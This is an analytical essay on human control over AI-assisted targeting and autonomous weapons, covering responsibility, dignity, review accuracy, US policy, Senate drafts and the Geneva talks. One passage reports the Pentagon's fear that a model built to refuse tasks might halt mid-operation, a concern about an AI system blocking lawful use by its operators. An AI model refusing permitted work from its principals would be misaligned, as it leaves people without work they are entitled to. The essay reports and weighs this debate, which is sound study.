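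An officer who approves a target may have had little control over the outcome, even though having a human in the loop and a record of their approval seems to close the responsibility gap. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents in complex automated systems and the press coverage of them. She found a pattern of people placing responsibility on a human who had only limited control over what the system did. Her term comes from cars, whose crumple zones absorb the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest operator takes the blame, which protects the technological system, according to a summary of her work by the ethnographers' organisation EPIC.

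The officer in the earlier example has five hours to review 110 nominations. Suppose the officer approves a strike on a crane truck that the model has labelled a launcher, and the driver dies. The log shows the officer's name and the time of the approval, but it may not show who lowered the threshold from 0.90 to 0.70 or who demanded that one person clear the whole list in an afternoon.

The log does not contain enough information to judge whether blaming the officer would be fair. If a clear photograph of the crane was open on the next screen, the officer was careless. If the officer could have asked for more time and did not, the officer deserves some of the blame. But if the only evidence available was the model's label, and the last person to question the pace was removed from the post, most of the blame belongs to the officer's superiors.

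Elish's cases were accidents, not air strikes, so they can't be used to estimate how often armies misplace blame in this way. Everyone can also be excused because everyone relied on the software. The ICRC notes that how these systems work and how people use them may make it harder to enforce individual criminal responsibility. It is fair to hold the officer in the loop responsible only if the officer knew, or could have found out, what approval would do and had a real chance to prevent it.

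### The dignity of the people attacked

Some critics would object to machines that kill even if the machines never made a mistake. Christof Heyns, a former United Nations expert on unlawful killings quoted by Heller, wrote that a machine "cannot do justice to the gravity of the decision" to use force. He believed a human should decide afresh each time, because otherwise the victim becomes an object to process. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that the rights to life and due process create a duty not to let machines initiate lethal force unless a person has determined, in each case, that it is morally and legally legitimate.

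People still make these arguments. *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), an essay on the ICRC's blog, calls the matter a moral line on which serious people cannot agree to disagree. It also objects that the person who authorises such a killing never has to face it.

Heller replies that the critics have idealised the human soldier. They picture someone who sees accurately, reasons well and controls anger and fear, but decades of psychological research show that bias, exhaustion and fear distort people's decisions, above all in combat. Few soldiers in a firefight stop to consider the value of an enemy's life, since most are trying to stay alive. The crew of a bomber at 25,000 feet never see the people they kill. In "signature strikes", drone crews attack groups of unidentified men because they show characteristics associated with terrorist activity. Heller argues that if reducing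 a person to data violates that person's dignity, many killings by humans violate it too. He adds that people chose what kinds of target the machine would attack, so the machine does not really decide anything.

Sparrow later turned from responsibility to respect, and a similar exchange followed. In *Robots and respect* (2016), he argued that autonomous weapons fail to respect the humanity of enemy combatants. A reply with nearly the same title, *Robots and Respect* (2016), argued that the supposed difference between these weapons and accepted ones is illusory.

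Comparisons of this kind show that the critics need to be consistent, but not which position they should take. Signature strikes have drawn heavy criticism, partly because the crews did not know whom they were killing. Someone who shares Heyns's view could conclude that those strikes were also wrong, rather than that autonomous weapons are acceptable. That conclusion is hard to accept, though, because the same reasoning would count against a lot of long-range artillery.

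Heller's other reply is that it would be wrong to reject an autonomous weapon for the sake of dignity if it would kill fewer civilians than human soldiers would. He quotes an example in which civilian deaths fall from 10,000 to 1,000. In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), he makes the same argument against Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic, who had defended the importance of human agency in killing. He concedes that no argument can refute somebody who holds that a dehumanising death is worse than a mistaken one. Sparrow does not go that far, and accepts that fewer civilian deaths would make a strong case for using the weapons, whatever the other ethical concerns.

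It is hard to see how a concern for dignity could outweigh 9,000 lives, since the people who would die also have dignity. If both options led to the same number of deaths, dignity could reasonably decide the question. Heller himself describes the lower death toll as a prediction that may be wrong. He thinks autonomous weapons could soon outperform soldiers in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in cities. He puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to use them.

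If Heyns's dignity argument is sound, it also counts against recommended strikes that a person approves in a hurry. Heyns asks for a fresh decision, and an officer who clicks through an algorithm's ranked list barely considers the people on it. Guyot and Moyes (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, written for Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons. They want states to stop basing target recommendations on AI until international rules exist, and say those rules should keep AI from being the primary basis for life-and-death decisions.

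Heller groups Asaro with writers who value human involvement because only a person can choose not to kill. This version of the argument requires even more of the officer, who must be free to spare someone the army could lawfully attack, even when the recommendation contains no error. Heller doubts that such mercy makes war more humane overall, because sparing a lawful target has unintended consequences and the emotions that produce compassion also produce rage.

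### Fewer mistakes

People also want a human in the loop because a second check should catch errors. Whether it does depends on which recommendations the person refuses. In the earlier example, a program with its threshold at 0.90 nominated 25 vehicles, of which 20 were launchers and 5 were not. The table shows how different reviewers would change that list, using illustrative refusal rates.

| Reviewer | Launchers approved | Other vehicles approved | Share of approved targets that are launchers |
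|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 20 | 5 | 80% |
| Refuses 3 of the 5 mistakes and 2 of the 20 launchers | 18 | 2 | 90% |
| Refuses one vehicle in five at random | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| Refuses 1 of the 5 mistakes and 8 of the 20 launchers | 12 | 4 | 75% |

Review makes the approved list more accurate only when the reviewer refuses a larger share of the mistakes (*c*) than of the correct recommendations (*f*). A reviewer who refuses at random refuses equal shares of both, which reduces the number of strikes without making the remaining ones more accurate. The reviewer in the last row tends to distrust the program when it is right. That reviewer still prevents one mistaken strike but also blocks strikes on eight launchers, and whether this saves lives depends on how those launchers are then used.

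Heller uses this possibility to limit the case for a human in the loop. He writes that automation bias does harm when the machine is wrong, but that when it is right the danger is undertrust, where people disregard good recommendations. He concludes that we should want people in the loop when we cannot trust the weapon and out of it when we can. This rule is incomplete for a commander, because somebody has to know beforehand whether the weapon can be trusted, and a program's accuracy can change from one province to the next.

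The legal scholar Marta Bo raised a different objection to Heller's comparison of people with machines. She argued that most armies plan to combine the two, so how they perform together matters more. She also doubted that anyone has good enough statistics on human targeting errors to make the comparison. Heller replied that psychological studies and records of soldiers' shooting accuracy give a fair indication. But he agreed that nobody can say in general whether software that recommends targets makes people's decisions better or worse.

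A reviewer is most useful when their mistakes differ from the program's. An analyst who looks at a photograph taken from another angle may notice the crane, while one who sees only the image that misled the model, with a yellow box already drawn around the truck, is much more likely to repeat its mistake. Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?* makes the general point that oversight can be meaningful if people keep independent inputs, but might be illusory if they rely on the same inputs as the machine. The accuracy argument holds only if the reviewer has separate evidence and some knowledge of where the program tends to fail.

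### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners and many states ask for "meaningful human control", meaning that people must have real, not merely formal, control over the use of force. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define the phrase precisely in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They proposed two conditions, tracking and tracing, which apply to the whole arrangement of people, procedures and machines, not just the software.

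Tracking requires the arrangement to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. One test is to change a fact and see whether the outcome changes as it should. Suppose a clinic opens in the warehouse beside the launcher. The arrangement tracks the reason to protect patients if the clinic is added to the map, the estimate of civilian harm goes up, and the officer delays the strike or picks a smaller missile. Tracking fails if the clinic never gets onto the map, nobody looks for it, and the strike goes ahead as it would have against an empty warehouse.

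Tracking can fail even when the arrangement responds to the clinic. In Maoz's example of the munitions factory, the model responded to the nearby hospital, but in the opposite way from what the officer's reasons required.

Tracing requires that the outcome lead back to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands its capabilities and possible effects, and who recognizes that others may legitimately hold them responsible. In the crane truck case, the officer who clicked might not know that the threshold had dropped to 0.70 or that most nominations at that level are wrong. The specialist who lowered it knew both, but perhaps thought that analysts would recheck every vehicle. Each of them understood part of the situation, and if nobody understood all of it, tracing fails even though the log names everyone involved. Tracing would succeed if the commander had known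 about the threshold, the error rate and the pace of review, and had accepted them.

Neither condition requires final approval by a person. A torpedo that a commander launches into waters known to be empty of civilian vessels may satisfy both, although nobody approves the particular submarine as a target. A recommended strike that someone approves may still fail both. This matters for Davidovic's argument against the human-in-the-loop ideal. The two conditions address dignity less fully, because an arrangement can respond to every relevant reason and be traceable to a well-informed commander without anyone having considered the person it killed.

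### When an officer has only the right to approve

In a hypothetical case, an officer on a night shift has a single screen that shows a label, a score and a button. The officer doesn't know how the program calculates the score, has two and a half minutes for each target, and has to explain every refusal to a superior but never an approval. When a truck appears with a score of 0.93, the officer approves the strike, which kills the patients in the clinic next door.

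In this case nobody weighed the patients' lives against the military advantage, because nobody with a say in the attack knew they were there. Nobody thought about the people in the strike's path. The officer could not have told this recommendation from a sound one, so the review made the list no more accurate than random refusals would have. An inquiry would still have the officer's name, the time and a recorded decision. The right to approve would have made it easy to blame the officer, who did not deserve most of the blame, and would have drawn attention away from the people who designed the screen and set the pace.

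The table sets out what the officer would have needed in order to provide each of the four goods.

| | Information | Understanding | Time | Freedom to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lawful judgement** | Facts about the target, the people nearby and the expected military advantage, from more than one source | What the software's estimates measure and leave out | Enough to weigh the harm and look for a safer option | Power to delay, change or cancel the attack |
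| **Fair responsibility** | Knowledge of what approval would do, or a practical way to find out | The system's known faults and their likely effects | Enough to act on a doubt | A real alternative, without punishment for a reasonable refusal |
| **Dignity** | Who is likely to die, and why they are liable to attack | What the strike will do to them | Enough to consider each attack separately | Power to spare people even when an attack would be lawful |
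| **Fewer mistakes** | Evidence that does not come from the same sensor or model | Where the system tends to fail | Enough to check doubtful cases | Power to overrule a recommendation that looks wrong |

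## What governments and treaty talks promise about human authority

An officer with the right to approve a strike has little control over it if they lack information, understanding, time or the freedom to refuse. Official promises about human authority seldom mention any of these conditions. Most use broader words, such as "judgment", "responsibility" and "oversight". What the promises require in practice depends on whom they bind and who can enforce them.

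### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American promise dates from 2012. Directive 3000.09 requires the Pentagon to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Read literally, this rule covers only the design of the weapon. Other rules, chiefly international humanitarian law, govern how commanders exercise that judgment.

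The sentence also doesn't specify when the judgement has to happen, so the directive does not promise a human in the loop. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who reads the sentence as requiring "broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where, and why" to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. On her reading, a person could assess the surroundings, decide to deploy the weapon and then let it operate by itself. An officer who checks that an area contains only enemy radars and then launches a Harpy would probably meet the standard, although nobody approves the particular radar that the drone hits.

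American officials deliberately left the phrase open. In a 2018 paper for the treaty talks in Geneva, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level of judgement differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even the functions of a single weapon. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who oversaw the last revision, said the drafters meant the current text to adapt to new technology, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

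There is a good case for letting the required level of human control vary. A ship's crew may have seconds to shoot down incoming missiles over open water, while a drone crew looking for one truck in a town may have an hour. A rule strict enough for the town could leave the ship undefended. But because "appropriate" is undefined, the Pentagon decides for itself what level is appropriate, usually in private, and outsiders can hardly ever show that it decided wrongly.

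Congress has responded with laws, described by Basumallik and colleagues, that require the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. The Pentagon must also report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Whenever it waives the directive, it must notify the committees and explain why. These requirements help Congress see how the Pentagon applies the standard, but they don't set a minimum level of judgement.

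Britain's Ministry of Defence used a similar formula in its 2022 policy on defence AI, calling for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry accepted that people could provide this by setting limits on the weapon beforehand instead of supervising it live. "Involvement" is, if anything, a weaker word than "judgment", since a person can be involved in an attack without exercising judgment.

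### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war 90 days, which ran out on 3 September, and required annual reviews after that. News coverage since the deadline has not reported a new edition, so the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued the update without announcing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April. If it did issue an update, the defence committees should have received a briefing within a month.

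Under the memorandum, the updated directive must ensure that the armed forces adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum never uses the phrase "human judgment", and "human oversight" appears only in a complaint that America's competitors neglect it. The memorandum instead requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. A weapon would meet that definition if a supervisor could watch it and stop it, even if the supervisor approved none of its targets.

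Commanders and agency heads remain accountable under the memorandum, but this provision appears in a passage about free speech, surveillance and civil liberties, not the law of armed conflict. According to a Council on Foreign Relations introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the memorandum places this accountability with the chain of command rather than with outside regulators.

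Some in Congress fear that the revision will weaken human control. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, told NOTUS that taking people out of targeting decisions makes it easier to kill and so easier to go to war. He had written to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what was guiding the update, but had received no answer when NOTUS spoke to him. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 put speed first. Basumallik and colleagues quote its claim that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

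Horowitz is less worried, because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. That is plausible, since soldiers do not want weapons that might attack them or miss. But making weapons reliable would address only part of Gallego's concern, because a weapon can reliably attack everything on its list, including a target that a person on the scene would have spared.

### A human "always in the loop"

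The Pentagon has publicly promised more human control than its directive requires. The official who told NOTUS that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" also said that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive contains no such rule and sets out a procedure for approving autonomous weapons.

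The statement is defensible if "in the loop" means only that a person decides at some point to use the weapon. But the Harpy's crew is also in the loop in that sense, so the phrase no longer distinguishes weapons that need approval for each target from weapons that do not. "Critical operational decisions" is just as vague, since it could mean every decision to kill someone or only the decision to begin an operation.

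The same official said that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". That statement identifies who will answer for a bad strike, but it doesn't guarantee the operator any real control over what the system does. Elish's accident cases suggest that operators need some such control before it is fair to blame them.

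In April 2026, about two months before that statement, the Pentagon quietly approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces decide what to attack. Only the outdated 2018 edition is public, but Bloomberg obtained the new one, and its report appeared in The Straits Times as *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. A new chapter on the future of targeting contrasts current practice, in which a human initiates actions, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

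These passages show that the Pentagon regards the human in the loop as a present arrangement that it may drop. They do not directly contradict the Pentagon's statement, which describes current practice, because the chapter is about the future.

The phrase "initiates actions" is also unclear. A human is on the loop if the AI starts a strike and a person only watches, but in the loop if the AI starts nominating a target and an officer still has to approve the attack. The Pentagon's Agent Network is supposed to work in this second way, leaving the choice of target to a commander. So an AI system can initiate many actions without breaking a promise that a human approves every target.

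The doctrine also warns forces against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix on earlier attempts to automate targeting states that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking". According to Bloomberg, the document acknowledges that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and requires "unambiguous ethical guidelines", which it does not supply. The doctrine keeps commanders responsible for compliance with the law of war, whatever automated tools they use.

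### The Senate's attempt to define judgment

Congress may write the human-judgment standard into law. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual bill that sets defence policy. The draft would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The directive requires only that weapons allow such judgment. If the draft became law, the Pentagon would be breaking it by building a weapon that allowed human judgment but training crews not to use their own.

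Commanders and operators would also have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". To give these phrases some content, the committee listed what each system must have:

- supervision by human operators, with a way to intervene or end the operation;
- a fail-safe that lets people take manual control;
- enough monitoring data for the people in charge;
- records of the data and logic by which the system selected targets;
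- compliance with the law of armed conflict, other international law and the rules of engagement.

In the crane truck case, a record of the selection logic should show that someone had lowered the threshold, and investigators could then ask who. The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses, and would put the Pentagon's operational testing office in charge of checking that systems work under realistic conditions. The Pentagon's budget request, however, would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

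But most of the list describes equipment. The monitoring data would give an officer some information, but the list sets no minimum time for each target and no protection for an officer who refuses. The officer on the night shift could have every feature on the list and still have only two and a half minutes per recommendation. NOTUS reported that the bill falls short of detailing what human judgment would look like, while the Arms Control Association described the list as an attempt to elaborate the principle. Both descriptions are fair, since the draft specifies what the machine must offer without defining human judgment.

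The committee took most of its text from a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the Republican majority accepted it. The committee also borrowed from Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. The Coons-Reed bill, as printed by the U.S. Senate (2026), would make "appropriate" more precise in a different way. It would require the secretary to sort autonomous weapons and AI capabilities into categories, according to the level of human judgement needed to reduce the risks to American personnel and civilians. The Pentagon would have to state its view of each system in advance, but it would still choose the level itself.

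The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Congress for a firmer rule guaranteeing that members of the armed forces hold "final decision-making authority over the use of lethal autonomous weapons systems". Even this wording could be read to mean that their authority ends at launch.

Specialists quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026) were divided on whether law can settle the matter. Lushenko said that both human control and human judgment are open to interpretation, and that some people argue designers can build the necessary checks into the weapon. Tsotniashvili called the provision a step forward but feared that, without ways to hold people accountable, it might preserve only the appearance of control. Davidovic stressed the responsibility of developers, whose decisions determine more of the outcome as a system becomes more autonomous.

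The draft would also bar the military from using AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States, NOTUS reported, and bar any AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It omits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal, made in a separate bill, to ban AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous technology, so the committee evidently saw no conflict between more autonomy and more human judgement.

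None of this is law yet. The committee reported the bill to the Senate on 15 June. According to Defense Daily's *Kaine*, Senator Tim Kaine expected in mid-November that Congress would settle it at the same time as the defence budget. Defense Daily reported that negotiators were still working around 21 November on a version that both the House and the Senate could pass. They could still change or drop the provisions on human judgment.

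### Anthropic and "all lawful uses"

While Congress debated definitions, the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over limits on the military's use of Claude, the Anthropic model running on its classified networks. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Negotiations failed, and in March 2026 Hegseth designated the company a risk to the national security supply chain, which shut it out of military contracts.

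Anthropic said that AI is not yet reliable enough for safe use in autonomous weapons, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that humans should make the final decision to use force. The company opposed domestic surveillance for a different reason, arguing that it violates fundamental rights.

The Pentagon argued that a private company should not decide how the military uses a tool when that use is legal. It also feared that a model trained to refuse certain tasks might stop working in the middle of an operation. NSPM-11 later made this position general policy. It requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or restrict an AI system that American forces depend on, and to end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly violate the policy.

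The courts have split. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down a parallel designation that Hegseth had made under another law, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the main designation by two to one. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quoted Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had written the law against threats such as foreign sabotage, not against an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. Anthropic said it was considering asking the full court to review the decision.

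Both rulings concerned procurement law and free speech, so neither decides whether fully autonomous weapons are acceptable. The dispute is still relevant to the Pentagon's promise. If a binding rule had required a human in the loop for every attack, Anthropic's limit on weapons would have blocked nothing that the Pentagon was allowed to do. "All lawful uses" allowed more than Anthropic's limit did because American law and the directive leave room for autonomous weapons.

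The Pentagon may have objected on principle to any supplier having a veto, so this does not show that it was about to put Claude in such a weapon. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, welcomed the September ruling on that principle, writing that no private company would now "insert their opinions in the chain of command".

Anthropic's two exceptions did not cover recommending targets to officers. American forces used its tools in the war with Iran, and a company that insists on a final human decision can consistently allow this, provided a person actually makes that decision.

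### What the Geneva talks agreed

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2023 they asked a group of governmental experts to draft, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", so the result could be a treaty, a political declaration or something in between. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) describes how the Dutch chair developed a "rolling text" of these elements from 2024 and revised it between sessions. In September 2025 Brazil declared, on behalf of 42 countries, that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states held this view.

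The experts adopted their report on 4 September 2026. They agreed on elements but did not settle the elements' legal nature, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). States disagree about how much control the elements demand, and Turkey reads them as not requiring a person to have constant direct control. On that reading, an army could satisfy them by assessing the target area beforehand and limiting what the weapon may do there, which is close to how Sayler reads the American directive. Because the talks work by consensus, any government can block a text it finds too strict, which gives drafters a reason to choose words that allow such readings.

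The experts' work then went to the treaty's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in the early hours of 21 November 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Most countries favoured binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference replaced it with "develop", according to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing Swiss broadcasting.

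The new mandate gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have, and a binding protocol remains possible. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", although Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Swiss law professor Andreas Ziegler was less positive, writing in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) that the treaty's 128 parties had failed to agree on a specific mandate to negotiate anything binding.

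The change from "negotiate" to "develop" matters less than it may seem, because a mandate to negotiate does not guarantee a treaty either. No state has taken on a new obligation, so until 2028 at the earliest, existing law and national policy will determine a commander's duties to the people near an autonomous weapon's target.

### Whether existing law is enough

International humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons without a new treaty. A commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will hit would break the law by launching it into a busy town, because nobody could judge whether the attack met the requirements of distinction and proportionality. On this view, the worst uses are already illegal, and armies need only apply the existing law. A specific treaty might also go out of date quickly. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, told NOTUS that a policy on AI can be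 outdated within six months.

Those who want new law reply that the general rules leave too much to each attacker's judgment. Suppose one army lets a drone search a square kilometre for twenty minutes, and another lets the same drone search a district for six hours. Both can claim that they took all feasible precautions. No existing rule limits the area or duration of such a search, but a treaty could. The CCW offers a precedent, since states wrote protocols on mines and blinding lasers even though the general rules of war already applied to them.

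The ICRC has argued for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot predict and those that directly target humans. States would restrict the development and use of all other autonomous weapons. The Harpy, which attacks radars, would presumably fall under the restrictions. Russia's V2U might fall under both bans, if Ukrainian accounts are right that it selects its own targets and flew at people in a market. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wants a similar ban on weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control.

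The ban on unpredictable weapons adds the least to existing law, since an attack whose effects nobody can foresee is already hard to justify, but it has the advantage of applying before the weapon reaches a battlefield. The ban on targeting people adds much more, and is harder to defend on legal grounds alone. Heller would object that it rules out even a weapon that would harm fewer civilians than soldiers would. The ICRC can answer with the dignity argument, and also with the practical point that a person, unlike a radar, can surrender or be wounded, which changes their status in a moment.

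The UN human rights office has also warned that unless states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, armed groups and criminal organisations may find them increasingly easy to get. A treaty could reduce the number of factories making such weapons and make exports harder to justify, though it would not bind criminals.

The greatest difficulty for the treaty's supporters is the political choice between strict rules for most states and loose ones that include the main military powers. In October 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a resolution in which 163 states called for negotiating an instrument. Those states could write a strict treaty outside the CCW, as others did with anti-personnel mines in 1997, but it would not bind the United States or Russia unless they joined. If the talks stay inside the CCW, both powers take part and can hold out for a weaker text.

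### Which promises cover decision-support systems

The Geneva talks concern autonomous weapons. A system falls outside that class if an officer gives approval, however briefly the officer looked at the screen. A treaty on these terms could ban a drone that chooses people to attack but still allow software like Lavender, which scores people for officers to approve as targets. Directive 3000.09 has the same limit. Other texts go further, but their legal force varies.

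| Text | Does it reach decision-support systems? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| IHL | Yes, because it governs every attack and the people who plan it | Binding, but with no specific rules on software |
| Directive 3000.09 | Apparently not, unless the software is part of a weapon system | Binding inside the Pentagon, which can waive its review process |
| NSPM-11 | Yes, as AI used for national security | Binding on agencies, but nobody can enforce it against the government in court |
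| April 2026 targeting doctrine | Yes, as part of targeting | Official procedure, with a general warning about over-reliance |
| Senate draft of the defence bill | Yes, at least in part | None yet |
| House draft of the defence bill | Yes, for mission planning and target selection | None yet |
| Future CCW instrument | No, on the current subject of the talks | Undecided |

The Senate draft would forbid the use of AI to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). NOTUS describes the prohibition as also covering the planning of attacks. If it does, the rule would apply to a program that proposes strikes to an officer. Even then, the officer's approval might satisfy the rule, because nobody has defined how much judgment the officer must exercise before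 clicking to approve a strike.

Members of the House Armed Services Committee worried about AI that generates target lists and operational plans. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that their version of the bill would extend the limits on autonomous weapons to mission planning and target selection. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained, in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, that the House draft failed to strengthen human oversight of autonomous weapons. Both accounts can be true, because a law can cover more kinds of software without requiring much more of the people who use them.

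In the defence act for 2026, Congress required a standard method for assessing the Pentagon's AI models, including their performance, testing and compliance with ethical principles. This should cover systems like Maven. Basumallik and colleagues report that the method is due in June 2027 and the assessment of major systems in January 2028. Major systems are those with at least 500 users a year, and Maven has more than 100,000. But Congress set no minimum level of performance, and the Pentagon will have used Maven in at least one war before the assessment is due.

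A 2021 Pentagon memo also sets out six tenets for responsible AI, including verification and real-time monitoring. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a review of how well the Pentagon follows them. The GAO surveyed officials from 10 of the more than 300 AI projects under way, including tools that identify targets and support tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the 10 officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use.

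Most of the ten project teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, but ten projects are too few to describe the whole department, and some were at an early stage. Nothing obliged the teams to do more. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets are "a memo, right, at the end of the day", not a department instruction. The division that helps staff understand the guidelines had permission in 2023 to hire ten people. By February 2026 it had filled three posts, and the GAO thought the Pentagon unlikely to fill the others.

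## Davidovic's argument against the human-in-the-loop ideal

Nearly all of these promises assume that an attack is better if a person decides on it. Davidovic (2022) challenged that assumption in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, published in War on the Rocks, an online magazine for national security specialists. She wrote that well over half the talks at a recent US Naval Academy conference had discussed meaningful human control, and that it often seemed everyone approved of it. She does not want armies to drop human control altogether, but she argues that it is sometimes impossible or an illusion, and that people who rely on it too much neglect other ways to make AI weapons safe.

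### Three points of input in CODE, and settings in Aegis

Davidovic's main example of a weapon with a person in the loop is CODE (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environments), an American project that lets one person supervise a group of drones. She takes the details from Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*. The operator gives broad orders, such as to follow a route or search an area and destroy targets in it. The drones rely more on their own software when the enemy interferes with communications. On a search-and-destroy mission, the operator can exercise control when drawing the box in which the drones search, when confirming the targets they propose, and when accepting their plan of attack. Supporters of human control like this arrangement because it keeps the benefits of AI, guards against accidents and leaves someone to hold responsible.

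Aegis, a ship's weapon system that dates from the 1970s, has a radar that can search for, track and engage more than 100 targets at once, too many for anyone to approve in turn. The commander instead chooses "doctrines", settings that fix in advance how Aegis will respond to each kind of threat. Aegis can operate at four levels of autonomy, and the commander can mix them. For instance, an officer could let Aegis fire by itself at missiles coming in from the open sea but require approval before it fires at anything that flies like an aircraft. The settings translate the commander's intent into the system's behaviour, although the commander doesn't make every decision.

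Davidovic accepts that this can count as appropriate human judgement, and that people can exercise judgement while they develop, test or field a weapon. She objects to a narrower demand, that a person must pick or approve each target. The Pentagon's directive doesn't include that demand, but officials who promise a human "always in the loop" seem to make it.

### The premises

The article is an essay for a general readership and does not number its steps. Set out formally, it contains three arguments.

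| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Whether a weapon works better with a person in the loop is a question of fact. Some weapons work worse with one. | For those weapons, safety is no reason to keep a person in the loop. |
| Tuning | Developers test a system together with its operators. If the results are poor, they change the display or the training until operators accept the machine's output more readily. | An operator's approval may involve little real control, even with enough time and a good explanation. |
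| Marked area | An operator may attack one target on good evidence. An operator can also mark an area and describe the targets in it on equally good evidence. Distance from the final decision makes no moral difference in itself. | If a weapon works as well without approval of each target, there is no moral reason to require approval. |

A reader can reject one of these arguments and still accept the others. The performance and marked-area arguments are about weapons that could attack without approval, while the tuning argument applies equally to software that only advises an officer.

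### When a person makes a weapon worse

Davidovic describes two kinds of weapon that a person might hinder. A ship's self-defence system may have to respond faster than any human can. In a swarm like CODE, hundreds of drones may share information and change their behaviour in real time, so that an operator cannot interpret what they are doing. She suspects that, if the aim is safety, insisting on human approval in CODE or in TRACE, an American target-recognition programme, might sometimes be misplaced.

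Someone has to decide what counts as an improvement before anyone can establish whether a person improves a weapon. Suppose a program makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. A careful officer refuses 15 of the 20, but also refuses 49 of the 980 sound ones. The officer reduces the number of wrong targets attacked from 20 to 5, but also reduces the number of correct decisions from 980 to 946, because the sound recommendations refused outnumber the errors caught. An engineer who counts every decision equally would remove the officer, but someone who lives next to one of the wrong targets would want the officer to stay.

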